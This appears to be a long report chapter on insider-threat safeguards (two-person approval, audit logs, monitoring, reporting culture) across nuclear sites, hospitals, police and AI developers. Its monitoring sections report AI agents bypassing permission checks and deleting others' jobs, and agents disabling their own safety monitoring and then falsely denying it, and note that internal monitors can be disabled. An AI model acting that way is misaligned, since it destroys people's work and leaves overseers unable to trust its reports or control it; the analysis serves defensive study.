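An approver stops a bad act only if they recognise it and then refuse to approve it. Suppose an engineer asks to copy a model's weights for a dishonest reason. If the approver has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the problem and an 80 per cent chance of refusing once they recognise it, the rule stops 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent of such attempts. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented for illustration.

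| Second person | Recognises the problem | Then refuses | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent colleague | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Friend whom the insider picked | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Junior colleague | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Colleague for whom approvals have become routine | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Independent expert | 90% | 90% | 81% |

An insider who can choose the approver will pick someone who knows little about the work and doesn't like to say no. A junior colleague may understand the request but be afraid to refuse it. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row will probably read the next one quickly, but would still refuse it if they noticed a problem.

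The three weak cases have similar results but need different remedies. The junior colleague's main problem is fear of refusing, so training them to recognise every bad request would raise the figure from 18 per cent to only 30, and giving them a manager outside the project would help more. Encouraging the bored approver to be braver would raise the figure from 16 per cent to 20 at most, so it would be better to send them fewer requests.

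An insider who is refused may also ask somebody else. If each competent colleague has a 48 per cent chance of stopping the request, an insider who can ask two of them in turn has a 77 per cent chance of getting approval, and one who can ask three has an 89 per cent chance. The organisation should therefore assign approvers by rota and show each one any earlier refusals.

The calculation leaves out people who never try because they know they would need a partner, so the rule may be more useful than 48 per cent suggests. It also leaves out partners who join in.

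### Why more guards can mean less security

Even if one approver stops 48 per cent of attempts, requiring two may not stop more. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan, who later wrote the guide to insider threats with Bunn, argued that American officials' rush to add guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could backfire. This was partly because leaders have an incentive to be seen doing something even when they do not know what would help.

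He described three ways this could happen. In social shirking, each guard makes less effort because the others are there. In common-mode error, an addition meant as a backup damages the whole system, as when the extra guard is the thief. In overcompensation, people feel safer and take more risks.

Bunn's 2004 reply to Sagan explains Sagan's numerical model of shirking, in which a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with a model in which each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The table gives results for both models, assuming that the force succeeds if any one guard does.

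| Guards | Whole force, if each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Whole force, if each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's model, a second guard helps a little, a third adds nothing, and a force of six is useless. With Bunn's change, extra guards soon add little, and in a larger force they slowly reduce effectiveness, to about 70 per cent with 15 guards, without a sudden collapse. Bunn considers his version more plausible because many sites have large guard forces, which suggests that experienced managers don't see effectiveness collapse. That is weak evidence if leaders hire guards partly for show, as Sagan suspects. Bunn's better point is that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is, and he proposed measuring it in the mock attacks that nuclear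 sites already hold. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't show how much real guards shirk.

The same effect could weaken approvals. Two competent approvers who work independently, either of whom can refuse, would stop 73 per cent of bad requests. But if each reads less carefully because the other will also read the request, and their individual chance of recognising a problem falls from 60 per cent to 35, they would stop only 48 per cent, the same as one careful approver. Any further drop would make two approvers worse than one careful approver. To avoid this, a developer could give them different questions to answer. For example, one could check whether the task needs this access, and the other whether the person is assigned to the task.

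The risk of common-mode error depends on what the second person can do. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal a model. If a developer gives a second employee full access to the weights, the chance that at least one is a thief roughly doubles, to 2 in 1,000. If neither can do anything without the other, both would have to be thieves, and the chance of that is one in a million if they are unconnected. Approvers should therefore be able to approve other people's access without having access themselves.

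### Two-party control at AI developers

Anthropic proposed two-party control in a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*, for all systems used to develop, train, host and run the most advanced models. Its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections describes a narrower system. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period. Anthropic says this makes someone who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights, so the system also protects against outside hackers.

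Anthropic also required extra reviews of some changes to the code that holds model weights or runs its security systems. Particular teams own the most important parts of this code, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it harder to pass off a change as someone else's. Partners that run Anthropic's models on their own systems must have similar controls, including code review by more than one person.

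Anthropic did not claim that the two-party system would stop every employee. Its policy promised no protection against "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined by access rather than skill, as people who already have access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. That definition covers the people who can use the two-party system. The system may still stop some of them, but an employee with a believable reason could get approval and then misuse the access. Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next steps, so some existed.

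The two-party system does not cover ordinary use of a model. An employee who uses an internal model to find a former partner's address never asks for the weights, so no second person has to approve anything. For dangerous questions about biology, the safeguards described in the report are mainly classifiers and monitoring.

Controls of this kind are now common enough that Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) include them in their model of a typical developer, built from published documents, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They study AI agents that write code, but two of their findings also apply to people. They found that published accounts often list the controls but omit who writes the rules those controls enforce. They also point out that code reviewers judge each change separately, not the combined effect of many changes. An insider could therefore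 add a harmless-looking exemption for testers and later widen the definition of a tester. Two reviewers could approve both steps without seeing what they allow together.

### The change to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's message. Changing it can alter the answers millions of people receive, without any retraining. In May 2025 somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

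VentureBeat published xAI's statement, which says that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change broke its policies and that somebody had bypassed its existing review of prompt changes. It did not explain how or name the person, but an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025) said that an employee was responsible.

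The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees could not alter a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers. Only the review requirement was a two-person rule. The other two measures could help people notice a bad change, but only after it had gone live.

xAI had already had a warning. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin, an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company reversed it, and Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". This was too generous, since the public had done the second person's job after the change was live. Both changes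 were also easy to notice. If an executive had Grok quietly favour companies in which they held shares, users might take months to see the pattern.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to other code that affected the bot. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the company quoted instructions it had never published. xAI was updating its public collection of prompts by hand, so outsiders could not have reviewed those instructions. xAI did not describe the update as unauthorised, and a reviewer may well have approved it without predicting the result.

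xAI was still publishing prompts in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Outsiders can read those prompts, but they can't tell from them whether the internal checks work. In March 2026 X was again investigating racist posts by Grok, as the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records. Grok had written these in response to users' requests, so they say little about whether employees can still change its instructions alone.

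### Where the rule suits AI

Two-person approval is most promising for rare acts with a clear beginning, such as copying weights. The time condition is easy to meet because nothing happens until somebody approves. The access condition is easier to meet for weights than for most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while research ideas spread through documents, conversations and people's memories. A dangerous answer from a model is more like a research idea, since an employee who has read it can remember it.

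Approvers also don't need to be experts in biology to recognise an odd request to copy weights, because few jobs require a copy outside the company's systems. The independence condition is harder to meet. The approver should come from another team, and the rule gives little protection if a senior executive can order both people to go ahead.

Removing a model's filters is also a discrete act, but its effects can be hard to see. A second person might have approved the setting that switched off the biological classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms if the request had described it only as an internal exemption. They would have been much more likely to object if the approval screen had also shown how many accounts it would affect.

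The two-person rule also suits changes to a live model's instructions fairly well. A reviewer can read the whole text of a short prompt and question an unexpected passage, such as one about South Africa. The July incident shows that the rule must also cover other code that adds to the prompt, and that a reviewer should test the model's behaviour after the change.

Two-person rules are a poor fit for ordinary use because there is too much of it. Having a second person spend 30 seconds reading each of the contractors' 133 million exchanges would have taken more than a million hours, or about 550 people working full-time for a year. Approvals would also have quickly become routine, and most reviewers would not have known enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer.

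A developer can still use the two-person rule for a small part of this work. It could require two people to approve a tester's project and its end date, then let the tester ask questions freely within that project. For the most dangerous tests, two specialists could work through the questions together, much as nuclear weapons crews work in pairs. This would double the staff time, which is reasonable for a few sessions a month but not for every use of a model.

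The other main drawback is delay. A researcher who needs the weights twice a month can wait 20 minutes for approval, but a programmer who makes ten changes a day would lose over three hours if each one held up the work that long. To reduce this delay, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes. Claude has no career to protect, so it may be less likely than a junior colleague to give way to a senior one. But if every team relies on the same model, an insider who finds a kind of change it misses can exploit that gap on any team, which is a common-mode error of the sort Sagan described.

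In an emergency, waiting for a second person can cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published frameworks name someone who can widen a model's use but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. A two-person rule should make narrowing easier than widening, by requiring two people to remove a safeguard but only one to restore it. Under this rule, an engineer on the night shift at xAI would have needed a second person to make the change to Grok's instructions, but could have undone it alone.

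## Logs, audit and monitoring

An organisation cannot have a second person approve every question its staff put to a model, but it can record the questions and look for misuse afterwards, or have software look for misuse as it happens. There is little evidence from child protection on either method, because most contact between adults and children leaves no record. Hospitals and police forces are closer comparisons, because their staff search confidential records every day for work, and some also look up relatives, colleagues and former partners.

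### Recording, checking and watching

An audit log is a record of who did what and when, kept where the people it describes cannot alter it. Auditing means examining that log later. In real-time monitoring, a person or program examines each act as it happens and can interrupt it. Many organisations keep a log but neither audit it nor monitor acts in real time.

A log discourages misuse only if staff know it exists, cannot avoid it and expect somebody to read it. If years pass and nobody asks about a search, staff will reasonably conclude that nobody reads the log. Investigators can still use it to work out what happened after a victim complains, but by then the victim has already been harmed.

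Auditing needs a reviewer who can tell legitimate acts from illegitimate ones, which usually means knowing what the person's job required that day. The reviewer also has to look soon enough for the findings to be useful, and staff have to see that the organisation acts when the reviewer finds a problem. Real-time monitoring has the same needs but leaves much less time to meet them. A blocking classifier, for instance, has to judge an answer before the user reads it. If alarms wait in a queue until the security team opens it on Monday, the organisation has a fast audit rather than real-time monitoring.

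### Hospital staff who opened patients' files

Hospitals give clinical staff wide access to electronic records because treatment often cannot wait for permission. Estimates of the resulting harm differ. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a 2019 study, attributes most reported privacy violations in healthcare to staff who misuse their access. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, attribute about a quarter of breaches to employees' unauthorised access. They also tested a very cheap response, emailing the employee.

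A trial published in JAMA Network Open ran at a large academic medical centre from January to July 2018. The centre's monitoring system flagged 444 clinical employees who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating and had no permission to see. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say that the system had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that doing so violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no email. Nobody in either group faced discipline until the trial was over.

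Four of the employees who received the email (2 per cent) opened records without authorisation again before the end of July, compared with 90 of those who did not (40 per cent). Those 90 employees did so another 326 times, 313 of them with the same patient's record as before. About a quarter of the repeats came within ten days of the first offence, but 17 per cent came more than 90 days after it.

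Logging does little by itself to stop misuse. The hospital had a record of what the 225 employees who heard nothing had done, and software had correctly identified them, yet two in five carried on. The others in the trial apparently stopped because they learned that somebody had noticed.

The difference is much too large to be chance, but the published account is odd in places. The title calls the trial nonrandomised, while the text says that the centre chose at random whom to warn. The methods section also describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to the trial and presumably comes from another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, so he had an interest in the result.

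The trial also measured only what the monitoring system detected, so an employee who received the email and then asked a colleague to open the file would have counted as a success. Everyone in the trial had already opened a file at least once, so the results don't show whether monitoring prevents a first offence. Most of these employees were probably curious or worried about someone they knew, whereas a spy might respond to a warning by being more careful.

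### Police officers who tracked people they knew

Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph the number plates of passing vehicles. Police officers can search a database of these records to find out where a vehicle has been. The system logs their searches and the reasons they give.

The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) lists dozens of cases in which officers allegedly used Flock or similar camera systems to track partners, former partners or people they hoped to date. The institute is a law firm that represents opponents of these cameras in court, so it has reason to look for abuses. But the list draws on media reports and public records, and nearly all the officers lost their jobs and faced criminal charges.

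Morales's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* describes an officer in Shively, Kentucky, who allegedly made 2,048 searches between January and May 2026 for two vehicles registered to the mother of his child. Investigators say he made 241 of them while she had an order of protection against him. He entered a drug investigation as the reason, although she was not the subject of one. In August, an automated audit tool that Flock had recently made mandatory flagged the searches, and police arrested him the next day. The log had contained the evidence for months, and counting the entries would have revealed more than a dozen searches a day, on average, for the same two vehicles.

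A Milwaukee police officer allegedly searched the Flock system 179 times in two months for a woman he was dating and her former partner. According to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*, he entered "investigation" as the reason each time. The woman discovered the searches herself on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website that publishes Flock audit logs released under public-records laws. The police department then withdrew most officers' access to the system.

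404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* describes another case, in which an officer in Orange City, Florida, searched for his former girlfriend at least 69 times, her mother 24 times and her father 15 times. The table compares these cases with two others from the institute's list.

| Place | Alleged searches | Period | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 | January to May 2026 | Flock's audit tool, in August |
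| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 179 | Two months | The woman he was tracking |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands | Several years | A reporter |
| Orange City, Florida | At least 108 | Several months in 2024 | A colleague |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 | Ten days | An audit |

The institute found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases it reviewed. Most came to light because a victim complained, usually about stalking in general. These cases may understate what audits achieve, since a department that catches an officer quietly has no reason to tell a newspaper. Some audits do work. ABC7's *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras* reports that police in Mooresville, North Carolina, were auditing their own use of the system when they found that an officer had allegedly searched it 31 times for personal reasons, at least twice while off duty.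 But the institute's list also leaves out officers nobody has caught, so it cannot show how often audits miss someone.

Even a small random audit would probably have sampled some of the worst offenders' searches. If a supervisor had examined a random 1 per cent of searches, the chance of picking at least one of the Milwaukee officer's 179 would have been 1 − 0.99^179, or about 83 per cent. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, is accused of making five searches, and the same audit would have had only a 5 per cent chance of picking any of them. "Investigation" looks like a normal reason for a police search, so a supervisor who picked the right entry would still have had to ask which investigation it was for and compare the answer with a case file.

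Officers who invented a reason for each search must have known that the system kept a record, but they evidently did not expect anyone to check it. An AI developer's staff could likewise assume that nobody would check a log of their requests to a model.

### One real alarm in twelve

Software can read every log entry rather than a sample, but it will flag many innocent people. Suppose an organisation has 5,000 staff, five of whom misuse its models, and its monitor flags 90 per cent of the misusers and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent people and four or five misusers.

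- Real alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alarms: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.5 ÷ 54.5 ≈ 8 per cent, or about one in twelve

The monitor in this example is very accurate, but most of its alarms are false because honest staff outnumber misusers by about a thousand to one, just as loyal employees outnumbered spies in the polygraph example.

An investigator should therefore respond to an alarm by finding out what the person was working on, and should not suspend or accuse anyone because of the alarm alone. A second check helps a great deal. If it passes 90 per cent of the real cases and 10 per cent of the false ones, about four real alarms and five false ones remain. But this works only if the second check uses different information, because a program that reads the same transcript may well make the same mistakes.

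False alarms are also unevenly spread, which can make the monitor least informative about the people with the most dangerous access. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 staff test models for dangerous knowledge, and the monitor wrongly flags 40 per cent of the honest testers but only 0.2 per cent of other honest staff. The total number of false alarms is still about 50. If one of the five misusers is a tester, only about one in 45 alarms about testers is real, compared with more than one in four alarms about other staff.

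It would be better to give the monitor the list of testers' assignments than to make it less sensitive for all testers. With the list, it could ignore a tester's question about pathogens during a project that covers them and flag the same question after the project has finished. Lower sensitivity would also spare testers from often being asked about their work, but the monitor would then miss a tester who carries on after an assignment has ended.

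Because most alarms are false, the first response should do very little harm to an innocent person. The hospital's email is a good example, since an employee with a legitimate reason could have explained it. A friendly email would be a poor response to signs of weapons work, however, because it would give a real insider time to destroy evidence. In that case the security team should pause the person's access to the dangerous model while it investigates, and restore access promptly if there is an explanation.

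### What developers monitor

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside Mythos Preview, describes how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. Anthropic's August risk report covers the same system in more detail. The company uses its models to read records of what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) have done for staff. This is mostly auditing, because it happens after the agent has acted. These monitoring models cover most internal users. They read all of some common kinds of agent activity and only samples, some very small, of other kinds.

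The monitors flagged around 1 per cent of ordinary internal traffic. A second stage of software filtered out most of these flags, and researchers read about 50 records a week. According to thezvi, who examined the figures in the August risk report, the second stage also discards many of the real problems. He is less worried if these losses are random than if they follow a pattern that somebody could learn.

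This system looks for misbehaving AI, and the April document explicitly excludes intentional misuse from the threat it considers. The monitors look for signs that a model has deceived its user, sabotaged its task, weakened security or tried to avoid being observed. A model that finds a former partner's address because an employee asked for it does none of these things. Anthropic could add misuse by staff to the monitors' instructions, but its own safety testers would then trigger false alarms.

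Anthropic admits that the monitoring misses some use and that there are simple ways to disable it. The company left the details out of the public document, partly so that future models would not learn them from their training data. Technical employees can read the full version, which helps them find and fix the weaknesses but also reveals them to the people best placed to exploit them.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without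 a record. It later added controls that would probably block such an act, but monitoring still did not cover all employees on these clusters.

At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It also built a real-time classifier for high-risk security tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had previously reviewed only a sample of most tests, and only after they had finished.

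Anthropic has a more ambitious plan. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards an "eyes on everything" state. The company wants to keep complete, central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". This could help to expose an employee who tampers with a model's training. It might not help with the employee tracking a former partner, because asking a model for someone's address is not critical development work. To catch that kind of misuse, the records would have to cover ordinary internal use as well.

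Other developers have published less about this. Delaney and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's safety framework, which discusses measures for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. They also quote OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external". These are statements of principle and do not specify how much internal use each company records or who looks at the records. Delaney and colleagues want every developer to disclose whether it logs all interactions with its internal models and whether it searches the logs for unusual patterns.

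### What employers and suppliers can see

A hospital or police force that buys an AI system sees only part of what its staff do, and so does the supplier. The employer knows who was on duty, which cases they were working on and perhaps who has recently divorced. The supplier may hold the logs and can compare one customer's use with many others'.

The Shively case needed both Flock's tool and the police. The tool could detect an abnormal number of searches, but the police had to establish that there was no drug investigation. Flock also supplied the tool to a small department that might never have built one itself. But a supplier has a commercial reason not to embarrass its customers, and Flock introduced the tool only after growing concern about misuse by police.

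Some contracts require zero data retention, which means the supplier does not keep customers' requests and answers after processing them and so can't help with a later investigation. A hospital has good reason to want this, because somebody could steal any extra copy of a patient's record. But if the hospital doesn't keep its own log either, nobody can investigate a complaint.

This problem is most serious when the user is a government. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI companies are poorly placed to police how governments use their models, partly because government contracts often require zero data retention. Legislatures often lack the access and capacity to do it instead, and much of the work is secret.

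Forethought suggests that the law should require comprehensive logs of the US government's use of AI and make them federal records, which would restrict officials from destroying them. It also suggests that software should report suspicious behaviour by AI to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a special court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would get more capacity to examine national security uses of AI. Forethought is mainly concerned with governments that abuse their power, but the same logs could expose an individual official who uses a model to track a neighbour, provided that the software also checks for misuse by people.

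Nobody has yet tried these ideas on this scale, and the number of false alarms alone would be a problem. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 1.3 million people who use the US military's AI platform, it would produce about 13,000 false alarms, far too many for a congressional committee to check. The agencies would have to do most of the checking themselves and send the committee only the serious cases, along with a random sample of those they had dismissed. Without that sample, an agency could hide a real case by calling it a false alarm.

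Anthropic's plan to keep customers' data for 30 days would end zero retention for its most capable models. One reason for the plan is that retained data has already exposed attackers who had taken over a customer's account and were using it against that customer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's commentary, predicts that heavily regulated customers will start to leave over the change. As a compromise, the customer could store the log and run the supplier's detection software on it. The supplier would not need to keep the text, and the alarms would go to the employer, which knows the context.

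### When an agent acts for an employee

A log that identifies an account doesn't always identify the person who used it. In Indianapolis, an officer allegedly used a colleague's login to search for his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so the log at first pointed to the wrong officer. Physical security keys make it harder to use someone else's account, as long as people don't lend them to each other.

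An AI agent may take hundreds of steps and start several other agents in response to one sentence from an employee. The log may record all of this under the employee's name. If one of the steps is harmful, the employee may have wanted it, or the agent may have either misunderstood the instruction or done something that no reasonable reading of it would allow.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two recent cases of this kind. OpenAI said that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied doing so. The company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no explanation that satisfied it. Nothing in the article suggests that the employees wanted the monitoring weakened, but an investigator who saw only that the change came from someone's user account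 might have suspected them. Conversely, a dishonest employee could give an agent a vague instruction and blame the agent for the result.

Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the log includes the employee's full instruction, a separate identity for every agent, and the permissions each agent had and who granted them. An agent's own account is not enough, as the false denial shows. Investigators could also give the same instruction to the same model many times in an isolated copy of the system. If the agent often weakens the monitoring, a misunderstanding is more likely. If it does so only when the instruction includes a particular sentence, investigators should ask why the employee wrote that sentence. Anthropic is already investigating incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, and is rerunning the models with small changes to the circumstances.

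It would be safer still to prevent agents from making any change to monitoring without approval from two people, which would also leave investigators with fewer of these cases to resolve.

### Privacy and chilled research

People ask AI models about their health, their managers and whether they should look for another job. If an employer logs everything, someone on the security team can read it and might misuse that access, as the police officers allegedly did. The system should therefore record every time someone opens the log, and a person outside the security team should check those entries.

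Monitoring may also discourage legitimate research. A virologist who often has to explain her questions may stop asking them, or may ask them from a personal account on a public model, where her employer can't see them. It is hard to say how common this would be, but it is a real drawback for a developer, because people who study dangerous topics have to ask alarming questions as part of their work. Matching alarms to each researcher's assignments would reduce unnecessary interviews.

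Having software read the logs first is less intrusive than having managers browse them, as long as people see only the exchanges it flags and the random samples needed to check its work. The organisation should also tell staff what it records and promise not to use the logs to judge their performance. Otherwise staff will assume the worst, and some will look for ways to avoid being logged. Privacy and employment laws may limit how closely an employer can monitor staff. Delaney and colleagues accept that these laws limit what a developer can report about the people it has flagged.

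Deleting old records protects privacy but can hide slow misuse. In the hospital trial, some employees reopened a patient's file more than three months after they first opened it. A system that kept only 30 days of records would have treated many of these as first offences. One solution is to delete the text of ordinary exchanges after a month or two but keep a record of how often each person triggered an alarm and why. That would be enough to reveal a pattern.

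### How well logs and monitoring transfer

To meet the access condition, the log has to cover every route to the model. The Next Web explained that one setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms disabled both the biological filters and the record of what they flagged. A separate system should therefore keep the log and raise an alarm if entries from any group of users suddenly stop.

Software is better than a human reader at recognising some kinds of misuse, particularly repeated searches for the same person. It is much worse at judging whether a single question about a virus was part of somebody's job. A developer can make this easier to judge by recording the purpose of sensitive work in advance. Police forces could do the same by requiring a case number that the system checks.

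Independent auditing is difficult in a small organisation. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief resigned after allegedly using Flock to watch his ex-wife and telling other officers to track her. His deputy resigned over similar allegations. An internal audit that reported to these two men would have been little use. The supplier, another police force or an outside auditor could have received the alarms instead.

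How quickly an organisation must detect misuse depends on the kind of misuse. The police officers typically searched for weeks or months, so even a weekly audit would have caught many of them early. A weekly audit would be too late for an insider who needs only one answer about a pathogen. The developer has to block that answer before the insider can read it, then use the log to find out who else has been asking.

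## Reporting culture

Colleagues often notice things that don't appear in any log. An engineer may mention over lunch that he has found out where his former partner lives, or a safety tester may still be asking about pathogens weeks after moving to another project. Whether anyone acts on these observations depends on the organisation's reporting culture, meaning what usually happens to a concern. The insider can carry on unless somebody notices that something is wrong, says so, and passes the information to a person who can deal with it, and that person acts.

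Internal reporting means telling someone inside the organisation, such as a manager, the security team or an anonymous hotline. A low-level concern is one that falls short of an allegation of harm, but involves a colleague breaking a rule or doing something that seems wrong. Mandatory reporting laws require certain people, including teachers and doctors in many countries, to tell the authorities when they suspect child abuse. Whistleblowing to outsiders means taking a concern to a regulator, a journalist or anyone else outside the organisation, usually without its permission. Whistleblowers may lose their careers, which is a much greater risk than the awkward conversation that might follow logging a low-level concern.

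### Why colleagues stay silent

Palmer, Feldman and McKibbin (2016) examined these habits for Australia's Royal Commission in *The role of organisational culture in child sexual abuse in institutional contexts*. They define culture as the assumptions, values and norms about how people in an organisation should think and behave. They found 4,442 publications on child sexual abuse in academic databases and used 41 of them. They combined these with Donald Palmer's earlier research on misconduct in organisations and seven of the Commission's case studies, including those of a childcare service, swimming clubs and a boarding school.

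*Why do institutions fail to protect children?* (Martin and Ricketson, 2017) presents the 41 works as 1 per cent of the literature. That figure is a fair indication of neglect but not an exact count. Palmer and colleagues left out 27 works on the Catholic Church because one book largely covered them, so the true number is higher. But many of the 41 barely discuss culture, and one mentions it explicitly only once. The case studies also all cover places where something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often well-run organisations have the same habits. Palmer's conclusions are best read as informed theory.

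According to Palmer and colleagues, an organisation's culture affects whether child abuse happens, whether anyone detects it and how the organisation responds. Some abusers plan from the start, but others cross one small boundary after another, and a workplace that ignores small breaches makes the next one easier. At an after-school service in Caringbah, a suburb of Sydney, the staff handbook told workers they were doing a good job if children were always hanging on them, which made behaviour that could have been grooming look like good work.

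Detection fails partly because people play down facts that would be awkward for them, and partly because they want to get along with colleagues. A court convicted Jonathan Lord, a supervisor at Caringbah, of abusing 12 children. One of his subordinates had earlier seen children on his lap and thought it "wasn't a good look", but she did not feel comfortable complaining about a supervisor. Another worker said complaints always seemed to get back to people.

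Even when a report reaches the top, managers may put the organisation's reputation ahead of the victims. Martin and Ricketson cite senior officials of the Boy Scouts of America, who quietly sent abusers to counsellors and then let them continue. Palmer and colleagues think this is most likely where members have come to value the organisation for its own sake. An AI company whose staff believe the world will be safer if their company wins could easily develop the same habit.

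One proposed remedy is to borrow practices from industries where failures are rare but disastrous. Junior staff would help design the routines they follow, and managers would review every occasion on which a risk appeared, even if nobody was harmed. Written policies alone would not be enough, because someone has to put them into daily practice.

### Reports about Larry Nassar

Larry Nassar, a doctor for Michigan State University and the American women's gymnastics team, abused hundreds of girls and young women under the pretence of medical treatment. Many of them spoke up. In December 2018, a special investigation by Michigan's Attorney General reported that about a dozen women said they had told university employees about the abuse at the time, the earliest in 1997.

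In 2014 a patient made a formal complaint about Nassar. The university's investigators consulted medical experts who all had ties to the university, and accepted that the treatment was legitimate. Nassar's dean let him return to work on conditions that included having another person in the room for sensitive procedures, but did not enforce them.

The US Justice Department's Inspector General described in a July 2021 report how the FBI handled the case. In July 2015 the president of USA Gymnastics told the FBI's Indianapolis office about allegations from three athletes. Agents interviewed one of them by telephone five weeks later. They opened no formal investigation and did not alert the FBI office or the police in the part of Michigan where Nassar worked. In May 2016 USA Gymnastics went to the FBI's Los Angeles office, which investigated but did not tell the Michigan authorities either.

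Nassar stopped seeing patients in September 2016, after a former gymnast complained to the university's police and spoke to a newspaper. The Inspector General, citing civil court documents, reported that Nassar had allegedly abused about 70 athletes in the 14 months from July 2015. Lawyers hired by the US Olympic Committee to investigate found that two of its senior officials had also known of the allegations since July 2015 and had told nobody else at the committee.

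In this case people noticed and spoke up, and their reports reached powerful organisations, but everyone who received one could assume somebody else was dealing with it. Giving each report a named owner, a deadline and a second recipient who would ask what had happened would have helped more than a hotline, which would not have helped much. The case also shows why an expert's independence matters as much as their knowledge, since the doctors consulted in 2014 were qualified to recognise abuse but were judging a colleague.

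### Logging small breaches

Nigel Leat taught at a primary school in Somerset, England, for 14 years before his arrest in 2010 for abusing pupils. An official review counted about 30 incidents of inappropriate or unprofessional behaviour known to people at the school. Staff had reported 11 of them to the school's managers and none to anyone outside the school. Most of the incidents would have looked minor on their own (he had favourites, for example), and nobody was in a position to see the pattern they formed.

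Since 2021, the British government's guidance has been that schools in England should have a policy on low-level concerns. The policy covers any concern, even a "nagging doubt", that an adult may have broken the staff code of conduct. Examples include taking pictures of children on a personal phone or seeing a child alone behind a closed door. Staff report concerns to the head teacher or another named person, who records what happened, the context and any action taken. That person usually speaks to the adult involved and reviews the records from time to time for patterns. If the behaviour might amount to harm, the case goes to the local authority. Schools also encourage staff to report themselves when they have done something that could look wrong.

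Small breaches are easier to report than suspected crimes. A teacher who sees a colleague giving a pupil a lift home can report that the lift broke a rule without accusing anyone of abuse.

Critics object that such schemes encourage people to inform on each other. A jealous colleague can fill someone's record with trivial complaints, and a shy or unconventional teacher may attract more doubts than a charming abuser. Some teachers may stop comforting distressed children. Nobody knows how large these harms are, because the evidence map described earlier found no studies of reporting structures. The scheme is fairest when people are told what their record contains and can respond to it, and when managers do not treat one entry as a sign of guilt.

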